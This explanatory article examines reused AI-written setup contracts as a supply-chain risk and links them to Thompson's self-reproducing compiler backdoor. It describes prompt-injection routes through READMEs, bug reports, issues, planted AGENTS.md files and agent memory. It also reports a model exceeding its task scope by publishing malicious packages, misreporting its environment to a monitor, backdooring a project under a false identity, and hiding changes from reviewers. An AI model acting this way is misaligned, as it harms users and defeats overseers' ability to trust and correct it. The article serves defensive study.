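# Can AI coding agents trust setup instructions written by an earlier agent? Thompson's compiler attack and reused environment contracts

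## What an environment contract is and why agents reuse it

An environment contract is a saved, reusable set of setup commands, checks and repair notes for one software project. An AI coding agent (the writing agent) produces it after working out how to get the project running, and later agents (consuming agents) read it or run it instead of repeating that work. This saves time, but it means the consuming agent runs commands it did not choose, based on work it did not see. Programmers have known a version of this problem since 1984, when Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) that planted a backdoor in a program it compiled and passed the same trick on to new copies of itself. Whether a setup contract could cause similar harm depends first on what it contains, who writes it and how many agents rely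 on it.

### Why getting a project to run takes so many attempts

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands, and use the output to decide what to try next. It usually works on a repository, the folder that holds a project's source code, tests, documentation and change history. Nearly every project relies on dependencies, which are pieces of software written by other people, and each dependency may need particular versions of others. Before an agent can change the code and test the change, it has to install the right versions of these dependencies in the right order. Agents often do this inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and installed programs. Docker is the best-known tool for creating containers. If the setup fails, the container can be discarded and a new one started from the same base.

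Agents do fail, mostly because the clues they work from are poor. The README, a project's introductory file, often explains how to use the software but not how to develop it. The configuration for continuous integration (CI), which runs a project's tests whenever the code changes, may depend on passwords or special hardware that the agent lacks. So the agent guesses a command, runs it, reads the error, fixes something and tries again.

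In *BootstrapAgent*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes environment contracts and found that its first drafts usually fail. They tested it on three public collections of repositories. Without learning from failed runs, the system succeeded on 18% to 40% of the projects, depending on the collection. With up to 20 rounds of repair, it succeeded on 84% to 96%. GitHub also warns, in *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*, that an agent's trial and error can be "slow and unreliable" and that the agent may be unable to download private dependencies.

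Normally, whatever an agent learns this way disappears when the conversation ends, and the next agent pays for it again.

### The parts of a contract

Fu and colleagues propose that the agent write the knowledge down in a fixed form. They define a contract as

C = (I, D, M, S, H)

and the table below gives each part with an invented example, for a small web application in Python.

| Part | What it holds | Example |
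|---|---|---|
| I | Setup commands, in order | Install Python, then a database library, then the project's other dependencies |
| D | Diagnostic checks that read the environment and change nothing | Confirm the Python version and that the application's main package loads |
| M | One minimal verification command, which must succeed | Run a short group of tests |
| S | The strongest verification command that can run locally (optional) | Run the full test suite |
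| H | Condensed repair knowledge for later agents | A note that the database library will not build until its header files are present |

The contract is stored in the repository as a folder named .bootstrap. The script setup.sh handles installation, doctor.sh runs diagnostics and verify.sh runs verification. The folder also contains a file of command metadata (commands.json), an evidence map that links each command to the part of the repository that suggested it, background notes for agents, a "failure playbook" and a list of safety warnings. Under the rules that Fu and colleagues gave their agents, the system runs commands that look risky and records them in the warnings list instead of blocking them.

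A contract is therefore part program and part prose. A machine executes the scripts as written, while a consuming agent reads the notes and the playbook and may change its decisions as a result. Someone who inspects only setup.sh misses one of the two ways a contract can affect an agent.

### From repository to frozen contract

In BootstrapAgent several specialised agents share the work of the writing agent, and the process has five stages.

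It begins with discovery, in which an agent scans the README, package lists, build files, project scripts, CI configuration and lockfiles (files that record the exact version of every dependency). The agent also notes which CI steps need secrets or outside services, since nobody can repeat those locally. A planning agent then turns this evidence into a structured plan that sets out the setup phases, the verification goals and the evidence for each decision. The plan helps later agents because, after a dozen rounds of repair, an agent can become absorbed in the latest error and lose sight of what it was trying to get running. In the third stage, a generator agent writes the .bootstrap folder from the plan.

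Verification comes fourth, and here no language model has a say. An ordinary program runs the scripts in a container that starts with a bare Ubuntu Linux system and a few general tools, and it records a trace: which stage failed, with what exit code and what output. The fifth stage is repair. The generator agent receives the trace and proposes a small change to the existing contract, leaving alone any command that has already worked unless the trace implicates it. Then the verifier runs again. In symbols,

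C<sub>t+1</sub> = Repair(C<sub>t</sub>, P, τ<sub>t</sub>)

where P is the plan and τ<sub>t</sub> is the trace from round t. Each draft descends from the one before it, while the plan stays fixed. A sanity check turns back any repair that would make the contract pass by weakening its tests.

During the loop, the system reuses one container because reinstalling everything for each small change would take too long. Before accepting the result, it requires a clean replay, in which the finished contract runs from the start in a fresh container. Setup, diagnostics and M must pass. S may fail, since a project's full tests can need credentials or hardware the container lacks. The system then freezes the contract, and later agents use it without updating it.

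None of these five stages requires a person, but Fu and colleagues say a project's maintainers must review generated setup instructions before adopting them in production documentation. They warn that a contract goes stale as the project changes. They consider over-trust the main risk, because a contract can preserve a temporary workaround, an outdated dependency or a weak test.

### What reuse saves

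Fu and colleagues produced a working contract for 197 of 212 repositories (92.9%). HerAgent, the strongest earlier system on the same collections, succeeded on 179 (84.4%). Thirteen of the 18 extra successes came from Repo2Run, a collection made up entirely of Python projects. On ExecutionAgent, the most varied collection, with projects in JavaScript, Python, C, Java and C++, the difference was one repository (42 against 41 out of 50).

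To measure how much a contract helps the agents that reuse it, the researchers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on each project once with the contract and once without it. The table gives the medians. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and vendors usually charge by the token.

| Collection | Time without contract | Time with contract | Total tokens without | Total tokens with |
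|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent | 285.2 s | 112.0 s | 597.9K | 115.7K |
| Installamatic | 337.8 s | 282.3 s | 594.4K | 312.6K |
| Repo2Run | 391.9 s | 309.8 s | 797.8K | 526.9K |
| Overall | 346.3 s | 249.5 s | 710.7K | 419.4K |

Overall, the median time fell by 28% and the median of total tokens by 41%. A narrower count, called active tokens in the paper, fell by 20%. The abstract instead reports 25.9% fewer tokens and 22.3% less build time. Fu and colleagues do not reconcile the two sets of figures, but their appendix suggests a likely reason for the difference. They compute savings project by project, subtracting the run with the contract from the run without it, and a typical saving per project need not equal the gap between two medians. For example, if three projects need 100, 200 and 300 seconds without a contract and 90, 100 and 290 seconds with one, the median time falls by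 50%, from 200 seconds to 100, but the median saving per project is only 10%. The table's figures are safer to quote because it is clear what they measure.

Two flaws in the experiment bias the measured saving in opposite directions. Agents without a contract still received the final verification commands, so they had less to discover than an agent starting with no information about the project, which understates the saving. But Fu and colleagues attribute part of the saving to existing build artefacts and partly prepared environments, which an agent on a fresh machine would not get from the contract's text. This overstates how much the contract alone saves. Each project also had only one run under each condition.

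Writing a contract took a median of 24.6 minutes and 43.8K tokens per project, and one project in ten took 79 minutes or more. Each use saves a median of about 97 seconds, so it takes about fifteen reuses to recover the time spent writing the contract. The first reuse may save as many tokens as writing the contract used, but the comparison is loose because a different model wrote the contracts. It therefore makes sense to share a contract among as many agents and users as possible.

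### How coding products save setup today

Commercial coding agents already work this way, in their own formats. The closest match is Devin, which works inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). When asked to set up its environment, Devin explores the repository and proposes a "blueprint" that lists tools to install and commands that keep dependencies current, and includes short notes on how to build and test. After a person reviews and approves the blueprint, a build runs it and saves the resulting machine as a snapshot. Every later session starts from that snapshot.

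Devin keeps one active snapshot for each organisation on each operating system, and by default it rebuilds the Linux snapshot about every 24 hours. So one approved change can reach all of an organisation's Linux sessions within a day. Each session runs on a fresh copy of the snapshot, and its changes are lost when it ends. Teams that want ordinary code review can keep the blueprint in the repository, as Devin's *Git-backed blueprints* describes.

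Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* recommends a similar process with less human involvement. The agent installs the dependencies in a shared terminal, where the user can watch, and then verifies the environment. It saves the resulting "Build" only if it succeeds, and future agents start from that Build. Cursor also suggests committing the configuration to the repository so that the whole team benefits.

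Anthropic and GitHub leave more of the setup to people. In the cloud version of Claude Code, a user supplies a setup script, or an organisation's Owner supplies one for every member. If the script finishes within about five minutes, Anthropic saves the resulting disk and reuses it for roughly seven days. For Copilot, GitHub takes the setup steps from a workflow file in the repository. When someone proposes a change to that file in a pull request, GitHub runs the file as a test and shows reviewers the result beside the other checks. Ellipsis, a smaller vendor, also caches whole images. Its *How to give agents the tools and credentials your build needs* explains that when one user forces a full rebuild, the new image goes into a cache that the team shares.

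Setup commands often run with more access than the agent gets afterwards. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI gives the setup phase network access and the environment's secrets, then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts the network before the agent starts work. This is a sensible precaution against an agent that misbehaves, but it doesn't protect against a harmful setup command, which would run while the network and secrets are still available. Anthropic runs setup scripts as root, the account with full rights over the machine, but withholds the environment's stored network secrets from them.

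People easily confuse contracts with two other kinds of saved knowledge that agents use. One is the instruction file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that coding agents load and treat as guidance. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. People write the file themselves or edit a draft that the agent generates from the code, and Anthropic expects teams to share it through version control, the system that records each change to a repository. The file may well include build commands, but no verifier has to run them before an agent relies on them. It can still change what an agent does as surely as code can, which gives attackers a reason to alter it. *dotfiles bootstrap*, a set of UT Austin course slides, describes a bug fix that changed seven instruction files and no runtime code, and concludes that these files deserve the same review as code.

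Agent memory consists of notes that an agent keeps for its own later use. Claude Code's auto memory can include build commands and debugging insights, and the first 200 lines or 25KB load into every session, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable feature called Memories. The UT Austin instructors forbid their students to keep durable knowledge in memory files because they are "unversioned, unreviewed, different on every machine". That difference between machines also gives mild protection, since a mistake that stays on one machine misleads only the agents that work there.

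| | Who writes it | Who reviews it | Who loads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment contract | A writing agent | An automatic verifier, and maintainers if they take the trouble | Any agent that uses the repository and its contract |
| Instruction file | People, sometimes from an agent's draft | Whoever reviews changes to the repository | Every session in the project |
| Agent memory | The agent itself | Often nobody | Later sessions, typically on the same machine |
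| Cached machine image | A build, from a script by a person or an agent | People can read the script; the finished image is much harder to read | Every session that starts from the image |

The products don't keep these categories fully separate. Devin's blueprint is effectively a contract, and its snapshot is a cached image made from that contract. The difference still matters to anyone checking what an agent relies on, because a contract's fairly short instructions are easier to check than a whole disk image.

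### The contract as part of the supply chain

The software supply chain is everything that goes into software before it runs, including other people's code, the tools that build it and the services that deliver it. An environment contract is part of that chain because it determines which outside code gets installed on the machine. A poisoned contract is one that somebody has deliberately altered so that whoever relies on it does something harmful. The alteration could be a changed command or a prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction.

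Engineers have several established tools for checking the files they receive. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version, usually by its hash. A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make, and it lets anyone check who signed a file and whether the file has changed since. Provenance is a record of who or what made a file, from which inputs and by which process. An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was made or checked.

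BootstrapAgent's evidence map provides limited provenance. It shows which repository file suggested a command, but the agents that choose the commands also fill in the map. A signature on a contract would establish where it came from, but not whether its commands are safe. If an attacker misled the writing agent, that agent could sign a poisoned contract and the signature would still be valid.

### One contract, 200 agents

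Sharing a setup changes how much the number of affected agents can vary, even when the average stays the same. Suppose 200 agents each set up a project for themselves, and each has an illustrative 1% chance of taking a bad step. If the chances are independent, the average number of affected agents is 200 × 0.01 = 2, and the actual number will usually be close to that. There is a 13% chance that no agent is affected (0.99 to the power of 200) and a less than 0.5% chance that more than six are.

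If all 200 agents instead follow one contract that has a 1% chance of being bad, the average number affected is still 2, but the actual number is zero in 99 cases out of 100 and 200 in the remaining case. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results spread around the average, rises from about 1.4 agents to about 20. The shared contract is more dangerous for an organisation that could clean up two machines in an afternoon but could not survive the loss of 200. A bad shared contract is also harder to notice, because no unaffected machine is left to compare with the others.

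But a shared contract needs only one review. If a reviewer catches nine bad contracts in ten, that review cuts the average number of affected agents from 2 to 0.2. Getting the same improvement from separate setups would take 200 reviews, and few teams would do them. This calculation assumes that the reviewer checks the version the agents run, so a contract regenerated every week needs a weekly review.

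The first case also probably assumes too much independence. Two hundred agents that run the same model and read the same misleading README are likely to make the same mistake. Their separate setups may then fail together, much as they would with a shared contract, but there would be no single file to inspect.

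## Where a false setup step can come from

A misleading README can lead 200 agents to make the same mistake, whether it was written that way by accident or on purpose. The README is only one possible source of a false setup step. The table lists four, with the access an attacker would need for each.

| Where the false step starts | Who could put it there | Access they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Material the writing agent reads | Anyone whose text the agent comes across, such as the author of a README, a bug report or a web page | None to the victim's machines or repository |
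| Software that a setup step downloads | Whoever controls the package or has stolen its publisher's login | Permission to publish that package |
| The place where the contract is stored | A dishonest colleague, an intruder, or malware on a developer's machine | Permission to change the stored file |
| The writing agent | No outsider; the agent does it | The access the agent already has |

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a poisoned environment contract written by an agent. Attackers have poisoned instruction files, packages and editor settings, and researchers have shown in tests that READMEs, bug reports and agent memory can be poisoned too. Applying these results to contracts requires only a small inference, because a writing agent reads the same READMEs as any other coding agent, and a consuming agent may trust a contract's notes much as it trusts an instruction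 file. Many of the figures come from security firms that sell protection against the attack in question, so it is worth checking what they counted.

### Material the writing agent reads

An attacker can corrupt the contract without editing it, by planting text that the writing agent will read while it works out the setup. The agent then copies a harmful command into the setup script or harmful advice into the repair notes. If the project still builds, verification passes and the addition stays in the contract.

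READMEs are the obvious target because agents go to them for setup commands. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes tests in which researchers hid instructions in these files. In the worst result, the agents sent sensitive data to an outside server in 85% of cases.

A repository can also be dangerous when nothing in it looks wrong. Mozilla's 0DIN team demonstrated this with Claude Code on 25 June 2026. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026), the agent followed routine setup steps and, in doing so, fetched and ran a program that gave an outsider control of the developer's machine. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware* describes three levels of indirection, each with steps that seemed innocuous. This proof of concept shows that the attack can work,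 but not how often it would. If an agent followed the same steps while writing an environment contract, it would record commands that looked routine, and a person reviewing them would see only what the agent had seen.

Bug reports can also carry planted instructions. In June 2026 Tenet Security, a firm that specialises in AI agents, disclosed an attack it calls agentjacking. The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. An outsider submits a false report, a developer asks the agent to fix the error, and the agent runs the attacker's code with the developer's privileges. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* adds that nothing distinguishes the planted instructions from Sentry's genuine advice on repairs.

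Tenet tested this on working companies as well as in its own laboratory. By 17 June it had identified 2,388 organisations whose Sentry accounts were open to such reports, and agents at more than 100 companies had run its test code, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. The two numbers can't be combined into a success rate, because an open account does no harm until an agent reads a report from it. The technique worked with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when their instructions were to ignore it, and that firewalls and the security software on the machines missed it. Telling the writing agent in its prompt to distrust what it reads is therefore a weak defence.

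*IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) has the largest trial count, with 4,176 runs across six pairings of agent and model. The agents were Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. The benchmark plants harmful requests in issues, the bug reports and feature requests attached to a repository, and the reported attack success rate is 79%. Some of the requests were to install an attacker's package, and others were to weaken the project's safety rules by editing AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The edits matter more for reuse because the altered file stays in the repository after someone closes the issue.

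Asking an agent to inspect a library before installing it does not remove the problem. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, planted text throughout a library's source code and had Claude Code and Codex assess its security in standard automatic modes. The planted text misled both agents. So an agent that checks a contract's dependencies faces the same danger as the agent that wrote the contract.

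### Software that a setup step downloads

A contract can be accurate and still cause harm if its command installs a package that the project needs but that contains malicious code. An attacker needs permission to publish that package, and usually gets it by stealing the login of someone who has it.

In 2026, package worms did this automatically and at scale. A worm is malware that spreads by itself, and the Shai-Hulud family spreads through public collections of software packages such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). JFrog, which sells software supply-chain tools, found that infected npm packages stole credentials from developers' machines and build systems and used them to publish more infected packages. These were real attacks, so there is no trial count.

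A variant named Miasma got into npm packages from Red Hat, a large vendor of Linux software. Microsoft (2026) found that it ran on Linux, macOS and Windows but seemed to mainly target Linux machines that run automated builds, which resemble the containers where agents set up projects. The malware stole secrets and republished poisoned packages with forged provenance, so a record of origin did not protect the next user. The npm team removed the affected material and tightened control over who could publish under Red Hat's name.

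The worms also left files for coding agents. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* reports that Miasma attached the same malicious loader to seven kinds of configuration file, including files for Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. Datadog Security Labs examined attack code released by the group TeamPCP and found features, still in development, that used AI agents to keep a foothold on a machine. Features in source code are weaker evidence than SafeDep's finding, which comes from infected projects. Unlike an AGENTS.md, these configuration files contain commands that the editor or package manager runs directly, so the attack works even if the model would have refused. A project folder can therefore do harm before the consuming agent reads the setup notes in a contract.

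JFrog reports that a rule refusing very new package versions fully protected the customers who used it. The delay gives other people time to discover problems, so it works only if somebody finds them fairly quickly. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) describes a malicious npm package, function-color, that belonged to a campaign nobody noticed for about two years. A waiting period of a week or a month would not have blocked it.

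Attackers who cannot take over a package can publish a convincing copy. *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026) describes a campaign that AIR Security documented on 26 November. The attackers put fake versions of popular skills (add-ons that give a coding agent new abilities) in 487 public GitHub repositories, and three security scanners passed them. The fakes worked as described while installing password-stealing malware. BootstrapAgent's verification would probably have passed them too, because it tests whether the project runs and doesn't check what else happened during installation.

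In principle, a downloaded package can also change what later agents read. Researchers at NVIDIA tested this with a compromised library that wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. Codex followed its instructions, slowed the program down and left the change out of its summary for the human reviewer. NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI, which replied that the attack adds little to the risk already posed by a compromised dependency.

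OpenAI is right that an attacker whose code already runs on the machine can do a great deal of damage without an agent's help. But OpenAI assumes that the damage stays where the package is. Discarding a container removes the malicious package but doesn't undo anything the package caused the agent to write into a saved file. A contract is such a file, so NVIDIA's demonstration matters more for contracts than for ordinary coding sessions, although it has no measured success rate.

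### The place where the contract is stored

Someone can change a sound contract after the agent finishes it. To do this, they need write access to the place where it is kept, which could be the repository, the cache of machine images, or a folder on one developer's computer. That access is hard to get for a repository with strict review but may be very easy to get for a folder on a laptop.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes the clearest case of a poisoned instruction file found in use. A coding agent on a customer's computer was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder and was about to install a package called function-color. The firm's software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. Nobody at the customer had put the file there or knew how it had arrived.

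Forever then showed in a test that a website could have saved the file to that folder without the user's approval. According to the article's subtitle, attackers actually do drop such files from the web. That is a reasonable guess about the customer's case, but the firm established only that there was one malicious file on one machine.

In tests, Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts, and Claude Code complied with a comparable attack about half the time, although Markovic does not give the number of attempts for either. The team used a harmless program in place of the malware in most runs and ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The rates are a poor basis for choosing between the two products because the team wrote a separate file for Claude Code with a different aim, stealing the user's login token. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve the change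 this attack needed, and it often refuses changes that look wrong. After the attack on Codex, every later Codex session on the same computer ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened.

Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. A vendor could decide never to trust a folder that any website can add files to. Forever is therefore somewhat too lenient in arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, on the grounds that an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. An agent that uses contracts will also have to decide which folders may supply them.

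Attackers have used project settings in the same way. Google Cloud describes a malicious configuration file for the Cursor editor that would have led a user to download and run an attacker's code. Someone submitted the file on 19 March to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many security scanners, and none of them flagged it for several days. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security-response firm, later confirmed it was malicious, and Google's threat researchers linked it to a group they already tracked.

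Prompt injections work particularly well in stored text because agents treat that text as their own. Vaughan (2026), in *Bad Memory*, summarises a University of Washington study of 16 July 2026 by Gadgil, Alexander, Sunku and Roesner, who found that harmful text already in an agent's memory or instruction files succeeded where similar attacks from outside failed. A likely reason, given by Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, is that many agents load saved memories into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a session), which developers train models to trust more than a web page or an email.

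Das and colleagues measured how long such text can stay dangerous. They built a simulated email assistant, not a coding agent, and had an attacker send it one email. The assistant saved part of the email to its memory. The saved text had no effect until the user mentioned a sensitive subject such as tax or health, sometimes 100 conversations later. The assistant then forwarded the user's private details to the attacker. The table shows how often the attack succeeded after 100 harmless conversations with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model. Each figure comes from 60 runs, and a dash marks a combination that makes no technical sense.

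| Defence | List of saved notes | Facts extracted by a model | Searchable past conversations | Recent conversation text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Save only what the user wrote | – | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Save nothing from a conversation that involved outside material | 0% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Cut each saved entry to 80 characters | 85% | 20% | 30% | – |
| Track outside material and block sending once it is in use | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

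The results depend heavily on the model. With OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini and no defence, the attack succeeded 85% of the time against extracted facts but only 15% against a list of saved notes. That list is the design closest to a contract's repair notes, since the agent receives all of it every time. With rates ranging from 15% for GPT-5-mini to 85% for Gemini, it is hard to predict how often the attack would succeed against a coding agent.

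These defences don't suit contracts well. Two of the effective ones stop the agent from saving what it learned from outside material, but a contract consists of such information, since other people wrote the README and package lists behind it. A team that applied either rule strictly would have no contracts. Blocking risky actions whenever outside material is in use is more promising, but in the email test it completely disabled some ordinary tasks, including any that required the assistant to read the inbox and then send a reply. A consuming agent under the same rule might be unable to download the dependencies that the contract lists.

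### The writing agent itself

A writing agent can also do harm with no outsider involved, using the access its user gave it for ordinary work.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes the best-documented case. It examines how Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model settled on publishing a malicious package on PyPI for the fictional company to install, and it spent most of a session of nearly 1,900 actions getting the package published.

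Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials in the process, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

This was a single run of a task that called for hacking, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It is also rare in the company's records. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In August its staff found a fourth while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. The four incidents involved seven runs in all. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts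 and looked more closely at the 9.2 million that showed enough signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Setting up a software project is very different from a hacking exercise, so these figures don't show how often contracts are harmful.

The follow-up experiments are more useful for judging setup work. Anthropic's researchers replayed the session from points close to the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, and in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Without a reminder, it never stopped. BootstrapAgent allows up to 20 rounds of repair. If the same effect holds there, a safety rule given only at the start of the job will be much less effective by the agent's fifteenth attempt to fix a failed build.

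During the incident, the model kept describing the real internet as a simulation. When researchers showed the same outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original session, the model had clearly reached that conclusion about 1% of the time. One of Anthropic's monitors, which looks for sabotage in a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its July report relied too much on the model's statements. A contract's repair notes are also a writing agent's account of its own choices, so it seems wise for a reviewer, human or machine, to read the commands before the explanation.

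In a simulated copy of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic also tested the classifiers that guard Claude Code's automatic mode, which people use for setup, and found that they would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth.

A separate case is closer to a poisoned contract. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the model spent 34 hours trying to put a backdoor into a real project that other people maintain. When someone challenged it, it used a false second identity to vouch for itself and rewrote the project's change history. This appears to be the incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August.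 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the model had internet access by design in the Institute's test and again ran without its safeguards against cyberattacks.

It was again one episode in a security test, and the target was not a setup contract. But an agent that can add a harmful change to a shared project could add one to a contract in the same project. A false identity and an altered history could also mislead a team investigating a suspicious contract, because the team would first check who had approved it and what it used to contain.

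### Contracts that go wrong without an attacker

Most bad contracts will probably be written without malice. Fu and colleagues warn about stale versions and temporary workarounds. Suppose a download fails because a server's security certificate has expired, and the writing agent turns off certificate checks to get past the error. The build now works and the clean replay passes, but every agent that uses the contract installs software without checking where it came from, which makes an attack easier. This continues long after the server's owner has renewed the certificate.

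Outdated documentation can have the same effect. In the summer of 2026, researchers examined llms.txt files, which websites publish to guide AI models to their documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that they found files on 120 domains with references to unclaimed names, which anyone could have registered and used to distribute malware. The researchers used a beacon, a piece of code that reports back when it runs, to see who was installing software from such references. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that the installations came from inside corporate networks and that Claude, Codex and an agent called Hermes were among those responsible. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, blamed agents that treat a vendor's documentation as "ground truth" and human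 supervisors who don't question it either.

Those websites' owners had made an ordinary mistake, and the researchers got to it before any known attacker did. A contract written from the same documentation would have kept the mistake even after the owner corrected the page. It would also have worked until somebody registered the missing name, so a reviewer who approved it before then would have had no failed command to investigate.

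## How Thompson's compiler attack survives a clean rebuild

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a backdoor, a hidden way past a program's security, that is still there after the program is rebuilt from clean source code that anyone can read. Programmers normally expect that if they remove a fault from the source code and build the program again, the fault will be gone. Thompson's attack defeats that expectation by taking advantage of how developers make compilers.

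### Why developers build a compiler with an older copy of itself

A compiler turns source code written in a language such as C into a binary, a file of machine instructions that the processor can run. Binaries are hard to read, so people who check a program usually read its source and trust the compiler to translate it faithfully.

But the compiler is also a program, and something has to compile it. Developers often write a compiler in the same language it translates, and can then compile each new version with the previous one. Rust's *What Bootstrapping does* calls this bootstrapping and notes that it creates a chicken-and-egg problem. Rust's developers wrote their first compiler in another language, OCaml, but abandoned it long ago, so building a modern Rust compiler now requires a slightly older one.

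GCC, a widely used compiler for C and other languages, is built three times. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, the machine's existing compiler does the first build, the resulting GCC does the second, and the GCC from that build does the third. In theory, the last two builds should produce the same results, and developers can run a comparison to check.

Each new compiler therefore depends on source code that people can read and on an older binary that hardly anyone does.

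### Thompson's three stages

Thompson gave his talk in October 1983, when he received the Turing Award, a leading prize in computer science. He explained the attack in three stages.

He began with an old student puzzle, which is to write a program whose output is an exact copy of its own source code. A program can't simply contain its whole text and print it, because the text would have to include the copy, which would have to include another copy, and so on without end. The solution is to store most of the text once and use it twice, first as instructions and then as the material that the instructions quote. The same thing works in English:

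Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows that instruction writes out the whole line again. Thompson needed two properties of self-reproducing programs. Another program can easily write them, and they can carry any amount of extra material, which they copy along with the rest of their code.

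The next stage shows how a compiler can hold information that its source code no longer contains. In C, a backslash followed by a letter stands for a character with no visible symbol, such as \n for a new line. Suppose the developers want to add \v for the vertical tab, whose numeric code is 11. They first write 11 in the compiler's source, because the existing compiler has no value for \v and would reject it. They then build the new compiler and install it. After that, they can replace the 11 in the source with the neater \v, because the installed binary supplies the number.

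From then on, the number 11 appears nowhere in that part of the source, and each new compiler gets it from the one before. Thompson thought this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. In this example the missing information is harmless and correct, but a reader can't recover it from the source alone.

In the last stage, Thompson used the same method to hide a backdoor in login, the Unix program that checks passwords. He altered the C compiler so that it mistranslated login, and the resulting program accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson had chosen. The source code of login stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the alteration and could have removed it and rebuilt the compiler.

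Thompson therefore added a second alteration, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new compiler. He needed the self-printing program because the inserted code has to include the instructions for inserting it again. He compiled the altered source once, installed the binary as the official compiler and then deleted both alterations from the source. Each time someone rebuilt the compiler from the clean source, the installed binary inserted both alterations into the new one.

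### Three generations of the same compiler

The table compares an alteration that affects only login with one that also affects the compiler. In both cases, someone builds generation 1 from altered source and then cleans the source before building generations 2 and 3.

| Compiler | Source code | Compiler that builds it | Result if the alteration affects only login | Result if it also affects the compiler |
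|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | Altered | An honest compiler | Poisoned | Poisoned |
| Generation 2 | Clean | Generation 1 | Clean | Poisoned |
| Generation 3 | Clean | Generation 2 | Clean | Poisoned |

If the alteration affects only login, generation 1 still compiles the clean source of generation 2 faithfully, so rebuilding the compiler once and then rebuilding login removes the backdoor. If the alteration also affects the compiler, cleaning the source doesn't help, because generation 1 inserts the malicious code into generation 2, which inserts it into generation 3. A reviewer could read all the source for generation 3 and login and correctly conclude that both are clean, but compiling login with generation 3 would still add the backdoor.

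A little notation makes the reason clearer. Let B(s, c) be the binary that results when compiler c compiles source s. If s is the compiler's clean source, h an honest binary of that compiler and p a poisoned one, then

B(s, h) = h and B(s, p) = p

provided that the same inputs always give the same output. Each rebuild reproduces the binary it started from. Clean source can lead to either result, so reading it can't tell users which binary they have.

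GCC's comparison of its last two builds can reveal many accidental faults, but it can't rule out Thompson's attack. If the process started with a compiler poisoned in this way, both builds would contain the same backdoor and would match.

However, the attack can fail by accident. A poisoned compiler has to recognise its successor's source code. If developers rewrite the part it looks for, it inserts nothing and the next compiler is clean.

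### Running Thompson's code

For many years, most people knew the attack only from Thompson's description. At a conference in March 2023, he said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked for it. Cox, who has worked on the Go programming language, asked for the code and ran it on an emulator of a 1970s version of Unix, as he describes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023).

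The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the poisoned one 12,918. When the poisoned compiler compiled the clean source, it produced another 12,918-byte binary. The two poisoned binaries differed in six bytes because each contained the name of its source file. After one more round of compilation they were identical, as the equation implies. Cox then installed the poisoned compiler, rebuilt both it and login from clean source, and logged in as root with the secret password.

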